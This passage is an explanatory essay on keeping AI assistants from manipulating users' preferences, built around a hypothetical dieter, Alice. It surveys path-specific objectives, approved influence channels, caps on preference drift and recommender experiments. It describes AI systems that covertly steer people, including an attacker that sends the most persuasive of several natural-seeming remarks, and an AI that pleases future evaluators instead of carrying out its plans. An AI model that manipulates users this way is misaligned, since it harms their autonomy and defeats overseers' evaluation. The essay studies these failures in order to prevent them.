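Filtering could mean keeping Alice away from any influence that isn't on the approved list. It could also mean letting her encounter the influence but giving the wishes it produces a weight of 0 when the evaluator scores plans. The filter should not apply to her veto, because she may want to stop a plan for reasons that nobody approved in advance.

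### The paperclip advertisement

The Alignment Research Center developed a related proposal in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and someone could tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears safe after it is gone. The researchers aim first for honest answers to unambiguous questions about things people already understand, such as whether the diamond is there or whether a person is alive and has eaten. These questions do not include whether a conversation has subtly corrupted someone's values.

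An appendix illustrates the gap with a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips. A person watches a ten-second advertisement that the marketer picked. Five years later, after what looks like ordinary reflection, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nobody who reviewed those five years would find anything wrong. If an AI serves whatever people conclude after reflection, it should help this person make paperclips.

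The researchers' answer relies on such effects being rare unless someone looks for them. Before watching an advertisement, the person had no strong view about which of many to see. Each would have produced a slightly different version of them, and they had no reason to trust one version over another. Almost all these versions think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. An AI that averages over them can discount the one version that favors it without knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that it was manipulative.

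The report gives no formula for this and warns that a formal version would bring many complications. In the simplest version, there are $N$ influences that looked equally acceptable in advance, and $u_a(x)$ is the score that the person would give outcome $x$ after influence $a$. The AI then uses

$$\bar u(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} u_a(x).$$

Suppose each of 1,000 advertisements would produce a different version of the person, and each version scores the paperclip life from −10 to 10. If 999 versions give it −6 and one gives it 10, the average is about −5.98. For the average to rise above zero, more than 37.5% of the versions would have to give it 10, with the rest still giving it −6.

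That could happen if many advertisers want the same thing. Christiano points out that two AIs are enough. If the second converts someone whenever the first fails, varying only the first AI's choices doesn't change what the person ends up wanting. He hopes to vary everyone's choices at once, but he isn't sure this is realistic, and he grants that several manipulators could easily push in the same direction. Fast-food companies already do, so most of the advertisements Alice might see tonight would make her want a burger slightly more.

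The protective AI must also predict about as well as the marketer. If it can't foresee what an advertisement will do to Alice in five years, it can't work out what her other versions would think. The researchers hope that an AI could sometimes reason in general terms about what an adversary is likely to attempt, but they call this plausible but far from certain.

### Who judges a world and who lives in it

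The AI could also be the manipulator. If people judge its long-term plans by whether those living in the resulting future will be happy, it may be easier for the AI to please those future people than to carry out a plan successfully.

The report therefore separates the human who evaluates a world from the humans who live in it. The evaluator judges a predicted world from outside it, which applies decoupled approval to whole futures.

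Someone alive today knows too little to judge the distant future, so the report has them choose a successor instead:

1. The AI predicts the worlds that could follow from its possible actions, such as locking the door tonight or leaving it unlocked.
2. The person asks simple questions about the version of themselves in each world a day later. If one version has eaten and another has missed a meal, they would probably rather hand over to the one who has eaten.
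3. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting the choice.
4. After a great many steps, the AI acts now in the way that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The AI doesn't have to predict that last person's opinions in detail. It can reason that future people will want to be safe and to have the means to pursue whatever they decide is good, and leave the harder questions to them.

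Christiano also describes the chain in years. If he watched someone in 2030, he might be unable to tell whether their life was going well, but he wouldn't just take their word for it. He would rely on a person in 2028 to confirm that 2029 was going well, and then on a person in 2029 to judge whether 2030 looked good. He finds this somewhat scary, but no worse than ordinary life, in which everyone trusts their own judgment to guide them through the coming year.

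Small mistakes can add up, though. If each year's judge has a 2% chance of missing some lasting corruption, the chance of getting through 50 years without a miss is $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$. Daily steps are easier to judge, but there are 18,250 of them, so even a miss rate of one in 10,000 would lower that chance to 16%. These rates are invented, and people recover from some mistakes, so the real odds could be much better.

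The comparison with ordinary life seems fair about the size of each step, but less fair about what might cause the drift, because people don't normally live with something that could search for changes each judge will miss. If Alice's score for a burger rose from −6 to 4 by one point a year, each year's Alice might find the next year's reasonable. Comparing her with versions of herself who met other influences might expose the drift, but only if most of them hadn't drifted too.

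The judges may also favour their own world. Christiano acknowledges that people could refuse to admit that their past went wrong, because if they admitted it, the AI would prefer a different past in which they never exist. He doesn't know how to handle this, and he expects other forms of decoupled evaluation to have similar problems.

### When foresight turns back into hindsight

Someone who sees a prediction that an advertisement will lead them to make paperclips can reject that future before the advertisement affects them. Rejecting it is easy because the outcome is absurd. A more realistic prediction might show Alice living in an unfamiliar kind of community, using technology that doesn't exist yet and following ideas about food that are new to her. She can't tell whether this is a good life, but she can see that her future self looks happy.

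If January Alice approves it for that reason, she is relying on the future Alice's judgment. Her approval then has the same weakness as hindsight evaluation, even though she gives it before anything has happened.

The same drift can come from the material that evaluators see. If the AI predicts camera footage of people's daily lives, the evaluator can form an independent view, unless the footage only shows someone writing that everything is fine. An evaluator who instead sees predicted reports written by those people adopts any overly positive view the AI has given them. In the extreme case, the AI predicts only a future person's rating and the evaluator repeats it.

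Future people could judge futures other than their own. This would keep the judges separate from the outcomes they judge, but they would have to evaluate worlds as strange to them as their own world is to Alice. Helping the original evaluator understand more may work better, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of her. That help would also be an influence channel, so she would have to decide whether to put it on the list.

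Christiano agrees that merely deferring to future people brings back the problem of manipulation. But he thinks the judgments his chain requires are fairly easy, much like deciding what to do tomorrow and then trusting the person who wakes up. The AI would keep people safe in familiar conditions, with normal food and normal air, while they became wiser at their own pace. Their reasoning wouldn't have to improve as fast as the AI does.

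This is persuasive as long as people live in familiar conditions, but less so if Alice can get the benefits of an advanced assistant only by letting it reorganise her life. Christiano admits that even without AI, it is hard for people to become the kind of people they would want to defer to.

### Cutting the path through Alice's preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to remove one kind of influence from an AI's objective. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Someone's political beliefs are an example. They remove any incentive for the system to control those beliefs, so designers don't have to specify which ones it should encourage.

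The method starts with a causal graph. In Alice's case, $A$ is the assistant's action, $S$ is what she eats, $Z$ is her preferences and $U$ is the score that the AI receives:

```
             +-------> S: her meals ---------+
             |                               |
A: action ---+                               +---> U: score
             |                               |
             +---X---> Z: her preferences ---+
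```

The assistant can raise its score by improving Alice's meals (the upper path) or by changing what she likes (the lower path). In a graph of this kind, an agent can have an incentive to control $Z$ only if a directed path runs from its action through $Z$ to the score. The X marks where the designers cut the lower path. They can't stop the assistant's messages from affecting the real Alice, so they make the cut when they calculate the score.

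An ordinary objective scores an action $a$ by $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is what Alice's preferences will be after that action. The path-specific objective is

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is what her preferences would have been after some default action $\bar a$. The assistant gets credit for what it does to her meals but none for what it does to her tastes.

Suppose Alice scores salad at 3 before and after any influence. She again scores a burger at −6, or at 4 after the assistant has soothed her. The default action is to send no soothing messages.

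| Plan | Ordinary objective | Path cut | Path cut, after her doctor has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order salad | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Soothe her and order a burger | 4 | −6 | 4 |

Cutting the path makes salad the better choice. In the last column, Alice would want the burger even if the assistant sent nothing, so the default already includes her new preference. The assistant can respond to a change it didn't cause, which it couldn't do if it used a permanent record of Alice from January.

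Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short route. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long route, because in its calculation the short one stays blocked even if it pushes the person. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

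That flexibility has a drawback, which appeared when the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took advantage of the result. Similarly, if the assistant changes Alice's tastes by accident and the calculation starts afresh from her current tastes, it will then serve the changed ones.

The result therefore depends heavily on the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate state would develop under some trusted policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how it usually develops or hold it at a recorded value. They note that freezing a model of someone's preferences, as the model-based evaluator does, amounts to the last option. This works if preferences change little, but otherwise it causes lock-in.

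The researchers tested all three options on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever it showed them, and users who clicked became more likely to return. They treated preferences as delicate but let the recommender increase users' loyalty by giving good recommendations. Over 100 runs, each option slowed the change in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

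Preferences still changed, even with random recommendations, and they changed faster with accurate ones because users kept seeing the same topics. Removing an AI's reason to influence someone keeps the person safe only if the influence it still has is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. It would fail if, for example, the articles that most interested a user also happened to radicalise them.

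Alice's veto adds another path to the graph, because soothing her can also raise the score by making her less likely to veto. The designers have to cut that path too, for example by using the neutral reference for ranking diets.

### Opening some of the paths

Cutting every path through Alice's preferences also removes any credit for useful teaching. An approved list would leave some paths open. Suppose the assistant can affect her preferences through information about her test results, $I$, and through emotional reassurance, $E$, and she has approved only the first. The score becomes

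$$U\big(a, Z(I_a, E_{\bar a})\big).$$

The calculation uses the information the assistant actually gave her but the reassurance she would have received by default, so the assistant can't raise her score by soothing her. If the test results alone would raise her score for a burger from −6 to 1, the evaluator can now approve a burger, though it still ranks salad higher.

Approving a way for the assistant to influence Alice restores its incentive to influence her that way. The assistant can gain by changing her mind with test results, so it has a reason to choose which results she sees and when. The approval allows it to show her test results but doesn't govern which ones it shows or when.

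Approved and unapproved influence can also be impossible to measure separately. Suppose Alice has approved the assistant influencing her through medical explanations but not through reassurance. Friendly conversation makes her trust it more, which leads her to read its explanations and also makes its reassurance more effective. To keep the first effect and remove the second, the designers have to imagine an Alice who trusts the assistant when she reads its explanations but not when it reassures her, and no experiment can produce such a person.

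Farquhar and colleagues cite a general result that covers this case. Experiments can't identify an effect along selected paths if some variable that the action influences lies on both a selected path and an excluded one. A simulator can still calculate the effect, because a programmer can give the variable two values at once. For real people, the designers would need extra assumptions and the right graph, which is hard to draw when nobody knows exactly where someone's beliefs end and their preferences begin.

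### Which channels deserve approval

Alice still has to decide what to put on her list. The researcher Nora Ammann offers a starting point by asking whether a change in values came about *legitimately*, which is separate from whether the new values are good. Judging the new values directly is difficult because the change also alters the standard the person judges by.

In one of Ammann's examples, a man falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts until he loves the music. In another, a woman joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but Ammann thinks the important difference is how far each person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because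 a recommender keeps offering videos about it falls somewhere in between.

By this standard, Alice can reasonably approve explanations of her test results that she asks for and can end when she likes. She has good reason not to approve nightly messages that she never requested and can't turn off. An app that she opens freely but gradually finds hard to close is harder to judge, because it may deserve approval in January but not in June.

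Alice's veto can help by letting her stop an influence while it is under way, but Ammann's standard requires more than the ability to stop it. If the assistant has soothed away her wish to use the veto, she can technically still stop the process, but it would be odd to say that she is directing it.

A commenter on Ammann's account raised a harder case. Someone is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so a careful person might first sign a legal agreement restricting what their future self can do. The arrangement is self-directed because the person entered it knowingly, but when their future self wants more freedom, they can no longer change course. The commenter didn't know whether to call this legitimate.

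The approved list is itself an agreement of this kind. January Alice and June Alice can both appeal to self-determination, so it doesn't settle whose decision should stand.

Another commenter compared some worthwhile changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's control over it. She still prefers the standard because she thinks giving it up would risk far worse results. She describes her account as provisional, and she counts preventing legitimate change as a failure, along with causing illegitimate change. A short list of approved influences is especially likely to prevent legitimate change.

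### Good arguments from a friend

Suppose a friend tells Alice that counting calories has made her miserable to be around, and Alice realises the friend is right. Most other versions of Alice never had that conversation. If the AI averages over all the versions, their views outweigh hers, just as they outweighed the paperclip enthusiast's.

When a commenter raised this problem, Christiano agreed that the method would filter out good arguments too, unless the person specifically wanted to hear them. He compared good arguments to food. Few arrangements of atoms are nourishing, but people don't want an AI to treat food as a suspicious exception, because they know they want it. Alice can likewise put her friend's arguments on the list. But if she can't tell whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, Christiano says the method won't help her find out.

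Christiano suggests that people could reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge one another, or talk only to those they trust. They could also commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers, although he warns that the time for such commitments is running out. Each option would deprive people of some of the benefits of conversation, which helps them settle disagreements, learn from others' experience and stay sane. But conversation also lets people mislead each other and play on each other's fears, and Christiano doubts that these harms can be cleanly separated from the benefits. He doesn't think that building AI systems that faithfully try to help their users would solve the problem.

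Christiano worries that a community isolated from outside pressure could keep making the same errors and reach insane conclusions. Approving influence only from trusted people isn't fully safe either. If Alice approves her sister's advice and her sister gets it from an AI, the AI influences Alice through an approved channel.

### Selected content in an approved channel

Wei Dai, who has often debated these questions with Christiano, describes an AI that imitates a normal conversation about philosophy while steering the listener towards a chosen conclusion. The AI might say nothing a sincere person wouldn't.

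In a simple version that Christiano sketches, the attacker generates a few natural remarks and sends the one that pushes hardest towards the conclusion. Suppose each remark shifts the listener by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker always sends the best of four. The average shift is then about 1.03 per remark, or about 20.6 after 20 remarks. Without selection, the total after 20 remarks would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and it would reach 20.6 only about twice in a million conversations. Yet each remark the attacker sends is one that it could have produced by chance.

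Christiano replies that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. A defending AI as capable as the attacker could see which way each remark pushes, and after a few it would notice that they all push the same way. He concedes that it might not know why, because honest reasoning also leans towards a conclusion when the conclusion is right, and the defender can't see the remarks the attacker discarded. He thinks this should matter only when the right answer depends on something other people know but the listener and their AI don't.

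Unlike someone defending against a stranger, Alice's designers could record the assistant's discarded drafts. Sending Alice a randomly chosen accurate draft would remove the selection that Christiano describes, but it would not help if training had already biased every draft in the same direction.

Dai first imagined a filter that flags anything an uncorrupted person would be unlikely to say. He saw that it could hold back everyone's thinking, since others' filters would flag as corrupted anyone who changed their mind in an unexpected way. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted rather than on what people worked out. Christiano would rather have an AI evaluate a message by its effects than by whether the speaker seems corrupted. He also hopes people can postpone the hardest moral questions until after the most dangerous period of AI development, but worries that they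 will keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them.

### Conditions that people don't know they need

The report on eliciting latent knowledge includes a case in which comparing versions of a person gives the wrong answer. Suppose human judgment depends on the air having roughly its present composition, and nobody knows this. Most other mixtures cause no immediate harm but slowly drive people mad. If an AI compares versions of a person across many possible atmospheres, most of them will be mad, and the majority judgment will be wrong.

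The researchers therefore propose a preference for conditions like those humans are adapted to, and this preference can override the average. They don't favour whatever would happen if the AI did nothing, because other manipulators may already have shaped that default. For Alice, familiar conditions might include seeing friends, sleeping properly and having time away from the assistant. None of these is an argument or a piece of information, so she could easily approve a sensible set of channels and still lose the conditions that help her think well.

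### Whether anyone can define manipulation

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* challenges the idea that manipulation has a definition precise enough for AI alignment. According to the essay, people usually call an action manipulated when it seems to come from someone else's free will rather than the person's own. This assumes that free will is itself uncaused. A very capable AI would instead see everyone's deepest wishes as the result of biology and circumstance, so the distinction between manipulated and free actions might stop constraining its plans.

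One replacement the essay considers is to compare what someone wants with what they would want if the AI did nothing. This penalises good advice as well as manipulation, because even plain facts can change people's goals. Another is to compare what they want with what an idealised version of them, with unlimited time to reflect, would want. This may separate good advice from manipulation, but it isn't clear that such reflection has a definite result, or how to train an AI to care about it.

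An AI could also give people information without caring what they end up wanting, which is close to what path-specific objectives aim for. The essay objects that a good teacher has to care whether students understand, notice when they are confused, and look for better explanations. What people want depends on what they believe, so trying to change their beliefs inevitably means aiming at their wishes to some degree. This is a strong objection to cutting every path, but a weaker one to a list of approved paths, because Alice can choose to let the assistant care whether she understands her test results.

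She can make that choice without defining manipulation, which is the main attraction of Christiano's approach. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) may eventually help her choose. It proposes a way to measure language models' influence on people's views and to separate beneficial from harmful influence on a basis that others can accept as legitimate.

The same difficulty arises in wording the list, because if Alice approves "helpful explanations", someone has to decide which explanations are helpful. The essay's author fears that an AI which wants some outcome and also wants to respect social norms would gradually shift the norms towards that outcome, while believing that it was giving good advice. Even if nobody may edit January Alice's list, the people and systems that interpret it can shift in this way. She would do better to approve things that someone can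 check, such as a doctor's letter about her test results.

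## Limiting which preference changes the later person can ratify

Suppose letters from Alice's doctor are on her list of approved influences, and the doctor writes that an occasional burger would do her no harm. In June she wants a burger once a month, and by autumn she wants one every night. Everything that influenced her was on the list, but the list doesn't limit how far her preferences can change. Designers can add a limit by restricting which changes she may *ratify*. Ratifying a changed preference gives it authority over what the assistant does from then on.

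Alice can refuse any plan at any time, for any reason, but a new preference starts to guide the assistant only if it falls within limits set beforehand. The rules differ because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If Alice refuses a good diet by mistake, the assistant falls back on something else that the evaluator approves. But if she ratifies a preference that the assistant gave her, the assistant gets what it stood to gain by changing her.

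The limits can apply to the size of a change, its content, or how long Alice must hold the new preference before it counts.

### A cap on distance and a budget for the total

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran write such limits as formulas. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole course of events $\tau$, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints.

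One constraint, reflective endorsement, gives the later self a say. Let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at the end of the period, and let $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$ measure how dissatisfied they then are with what happened. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The AI may use a policy only if

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

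where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of regret that the designers tolerate.

This wouldn't protect Alice on its own, because if she ends up content with junk food, she'll have no regrets. It also depends on the date, since she might endorse her year in June and regret it in December. Kanwal and Tran mention checking endorsement over a longer window instead.

They therefore add a limit on influence. Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, such as intervening as little as possible. At each time $t$, the influence is the distance $d$ between the preferences the person would have on average under the two policies:

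$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The policy has to satisfy both

$$\Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B.$$

So $\delta_{\max}$ caps the distance at any one time, and $B$ is a budget for the sum of the distances.

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much Alice likes fast food, and that number would stay at 0.3 without the assistant. The cap is 0.2, the budget is 1, and each step is a week.

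| What the assistant does to Alice's taste | Largest distance | Total over ten weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.05 every week | 0.5 | 2.75 | Breaks the cap in week 5 |
| Raises it by 0.15 at once, for good | 0.15 | 1.5 | Breaks the budget in week 7 |
| Raises it by 0.2 for five weeks, after which it returns to 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | Passes |
| Raises it by 0.1 at once, for good | 0.1 | 1 | Passes |

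The weekly drift reaches the cap of 0.2 in week four and exceeds it in week five, when the total is only 0.75. The lasting shift of 0.15 never reaches the cap, but it uses up the budget.

Oddly, the budget allows a five-week craze but forbids a smaller lasting change. The formula also ignores direction, so it would forbid a lasting *drop* of 0.15 in Alice's taste for fast food, even though she might be very glad of it. The largest permanent change it allows is $B$ divided by the number of steps, which is 0.1 over ten weeks but only about 0.02 over a year, so the limit gets stricter the longer she uses the assistant. Designers could let the budget grow with time, but then it would limit only her average distance from the baseline.

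Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. As written, though, it limits distance from the baseline. A jump of 0.2 in a single week passes, while a drift of 0.01 a week fails in week 21. A real speed limit would compare each week with the one before:

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_{t+1}],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t]\big) \le v.$$

A speed limit of $v = 0.05$ per week would stop a sudden conversion, but it would let the assistant move Alice from 0.3 to 1 in 14 weeks. The paper's formula therefore protects her better against slow drift. Designers who also worry about sudden changes could use both.

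The formula has another gap because it compares averages. Suppose a heated argument about food would leave Alice equally likely to end up at 0 or 0.6. Her average is still 0.3, so the measured influence is zero, even though the argument is certain to move her further than the cap allows. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would detect this change.

Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but the designers, rather than the person whose preferences are at stake, choose the cap, the budget, the baseline and the way of measuring distance. The paper acknowledges this and presents its constraints as one possible set that reflects moral choices. Alice could make some of those choices herself, for example by asking in her January interview for a generous cap on changes to her taste in food and a tight one on changes to her politics.

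These constraints also govern what the AI does to people, but they don't settle how much authority a preference should have once it is out of bounds. In the hybrid, the evaluator could count a changed preference only up to the limit. If Alice's taste for fast food has reached 0.7, the baseline is still 0.3 and the limit is 0.5, the evaluator would score plans as if her taste were 0.5. She could still veto any of those plans.

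### Limits on what the new preference is about

The size of a preference change is a crude test because it doesn't reliably show whether the change is important or harmful. Two of the other constraints in *Constructive Alignment* depend on what has changed.

Inner coherence concerns conflict within a person. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. Someone may take on more work to support their family, for example, until the work itself keeps them from their family. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree at each time, the AI must keep

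$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $s_t$ is the person's situation, including their beliefs, and $\gamma$ can give later conflicts less weight.

This seems sensible for the overworked parent but could backfire for Alice. In January she craves burgers and values her health, so her layers already conflict. The assistant can reduce the conflict by removing her concern for her health, which is what she feared. In the family example, Kanwal and Tran suggest changing the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again. But the formula measures only disagreement, so it is satisfied no matter which layer changes. To protect Alice, designers would have to add a rule about which layers the assistant may not change.

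Epistemic integrity concerns facts. For every belief $b^{(j)}$ that shapes a person's preferences, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t).$$

The assistant therefore can't win Alice over by telling her that burgers have no effect on her blood pressure if they do. The constraint deliberately doesn't apply to moral disagreement. It probably also permits telling her "you worry too much", which is hard to check as a statement of fact. It could block some honest teaching, because a simplified explanation may make one belief less accurate until the next lesson corrects it.

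The hybrid also needs to bar the later self from ratifying the loss of her own veto or a loosening of the limits on what she can ratify, for the same reason that she can't be free to revise all her January weights.

### Scoring by the person who would have existed anyway

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also use a baseline, but they build it into the score. Their natural shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing:

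$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and the inner sum averages over the different people one might have become.

The natural shifts objective removes one kind of lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. Under initial reward, the AI does best by showing him conspiracy material forever. But Bob would return to his natural state after one step if the AI did nothing, so the natural shifts objective uses influenced Bob's scores for the first step and natural Bob's scores after that. Over three steps, constant exposure earns $100 - 100 - 100 = -100$. Exposing him once and then leaving him alone earns $100 + 10 + 10 = 120$, the highest possible total.

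It doesn't help Derek, the reluctant poet. Without the AI he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the objective keeps scoring his life by that dream and the AI keeps pushing him to write. Clickbait causes a similar problem. The objective scores every headline as a reader who had never lost trust in the recommender would, so the recommender keeps serving clickbait. In both cases, the AI ignores what people learned from the experience because they would not have had that experience without the AI.

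A stricter version, constrained real-time reward, lets the current self do the scoring but forbids any influence. The AI maximises real-time reward subject to

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The person must be exactly as likely to go through any series of preferences as they would be without the AI. This is roughly a cap of zero, and it also catches changes that comparing averages would miss. Exposing Bob changes him, so the AI has to leave him alone. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, doing nothing was the only optimal policy.

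Neither objective would lead an assistant to help people become better than they would have been anyway. An assistant that taught Alice to enjoy cooking would get no credit for her new enjoyment under natural shifts, and under constrained real-time reward, an assistant wouldn't be allowed to teach her at all.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that permits some influence. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

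$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total when the version of the person with preferences $\theta$ scores every step. The set $\Theta$ contains every version that the AI could bring about under some policy. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for any version without becoming worse for another.

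In Bob's case only inaction passes. Suppose a policy exposes him to conspiracy theories $n$ times on average over $H$ steps. Natural Bob gives it

$$-100n + 10(H-n) = 10H - 110n,$$

and he gives inaction $10H$. He therefore rejects any policy with $n$ above zero. Influenced Bob would love the exposure, but he can't outvote natural Bob. He also can't object to being left alone, although he scores it at −100, because inaction is the standard of comparison and always passes.

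The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as inaction. Suppose a feed already shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, and a designer treats that as the default. A new policy would leave them out at $m$ steps. Influenced Bob values the default at $100H$ and the new policy at $100H - 200m$, so he rejects any policy with $m > 0$, and the rule requires constant exposure. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing with a world in which the system doesn't exist, but designers improving an existing product may be tempted to use the current product as the default.

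Diana's problem has the same numbers as Bob's, so the test also forbids the personal trainer from nudging her. The test would let an assistant find Alice a cheaper shop for groceries that every version of her wants. But a more persuasive AI could bring about more versions of her, and each can veto its actions. If the assistant *could* turn Alice against vegetables, that imaginary Alice could forbid it to order a salad today. The hybrid is less restrictive because it depends only on the judgments of the initial self and the actual later self.

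Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is conservative and suggest that if no useful policy passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that such rules become trivial unless someone decides which changes count as improvements. Both points seem right. A video app that some version of its users would always regret may not be worth building, but the same reasoning would also rule out most schools.

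### Experiments on simulated users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising preference shifts and made an early attempt to measure unwanted shifts before users experience them. They argued that designers should first predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, then compare the prediction with shifts they consider safe.

The researchers simulated users who chose items from a feed at each step. Users mostly picked what they liked, and their tastes gradually moved towards whatever the feed made convenient. Certain tastes made users more predictable, and a recommender could therefore increase engagement by steering users towards those tastes. The researchers then trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model's only inputs were what the feed had offered and what users had chosen, and it learned to predict how their preferences would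 change under a new recommender.

The ideal baseline would be a person who could see all available content and freely direct their own development. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers instead used a recommender that picks items at random. They trained some recommenders only to maximise engagement. They trained others to give equal weight to three goals: engagement, appeal to users' initial preferences, and appeal to the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

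| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes in ways that made its choices look bad by their old standards. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't. The large gain in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

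These scores used the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers trained and judged recommenders with their predictive model instead, the penalised one still scored higher. But the model predicted a score of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, whose true score was 3.36. Its prediction for the penalised one was much closer, at 15.15 against a true score of 15.52. The predictions were good enough for choosing between the two, but the error is more worrying for a cap, which depends on the score itself being right. A designer who approved every recommender with a predicted score above 7 would have approved the manipulative one.

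The researchers list other limits. They had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices, although a moderately wrong assumption did little damage in one test. They also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The random feed moved users' tastes too, in roughly the opposite direction from the other recommenders, so it wasn't neutral.

Later work considers users who set limits for themselves. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a simulated user starts with an opinion of −1 while the platform keeps recommending content at 1. A passive user drifts the furthest, while one who steadily cuts back returns to their original opinion but eventually gets nothing from the platform. Users who adjust how much they follow the recommendations do best, ending each block of steps within 0.1 of their original opinion, although they can drift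 further within a block. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks, where recommendations also draw on people's trust in their friends.

This is an attractive alternative to a cap that designers impose. But the simulated user always remembers the original opinion and wants to return to it. Once the assistant has soothed Alice, she doesn't want to return to hers, so she would need an evaluator or a friend to remember it for her.

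### Waiting before a new preference counts

Designers could also make Alice wait. She could stop a diet tonight, but the assistant would start ordering burgers only if she still wanted them a month later and had said so several times.

Repeated confirmation should work well against passing moods. If tiredness makes her ask for burgers on 30% of days, independently from one day to the next, the chance that she asks on all three chosen days is $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. If she has really changed her mind and asks on 95% of days, the chance is about 86%. But it is also about 86% if the assistant changed her mind and she now asks just as often, so repeated confirmation can't show where a settled preference came from.

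A person's answer can also depend on how soon the choice takes effect. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes. Suppose a burger gives Alice 5 points of pleasure at once and takes away 8 points of health later, and she halves the value of anything in the future. Tonight the burger is worth $5 - 4 = 1$ to her, so she wants it. Asked about a burger next week, she halves both amounts and gets $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$, so she refuses. An interviewer could therefore ask about next week's meals instead of tonight's, which might help as much as a long wait.

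What the assistant does during the wait probably matters more than how long the wait lasts. If it can keep reassuring Alice every evening, a month's delay gives it 30 more chances to influence her. The assistant would do better to stay off the subject until the wait is over. In Bob's case, a single quiet step would return him to his natural state, and he would then not want to ratify the change. But we learn nothing from a quiet period if the change is permanent.

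Asking repeatedly may also strengthen the preference. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak or uncertain. The way someone asks about a preference can also help create it. If Alice has told an interviewer three times that she wants burgers, she may want them a little more than she did at first. Asking fewer questions, spaced further apart and worded differently, might reduce this effect.

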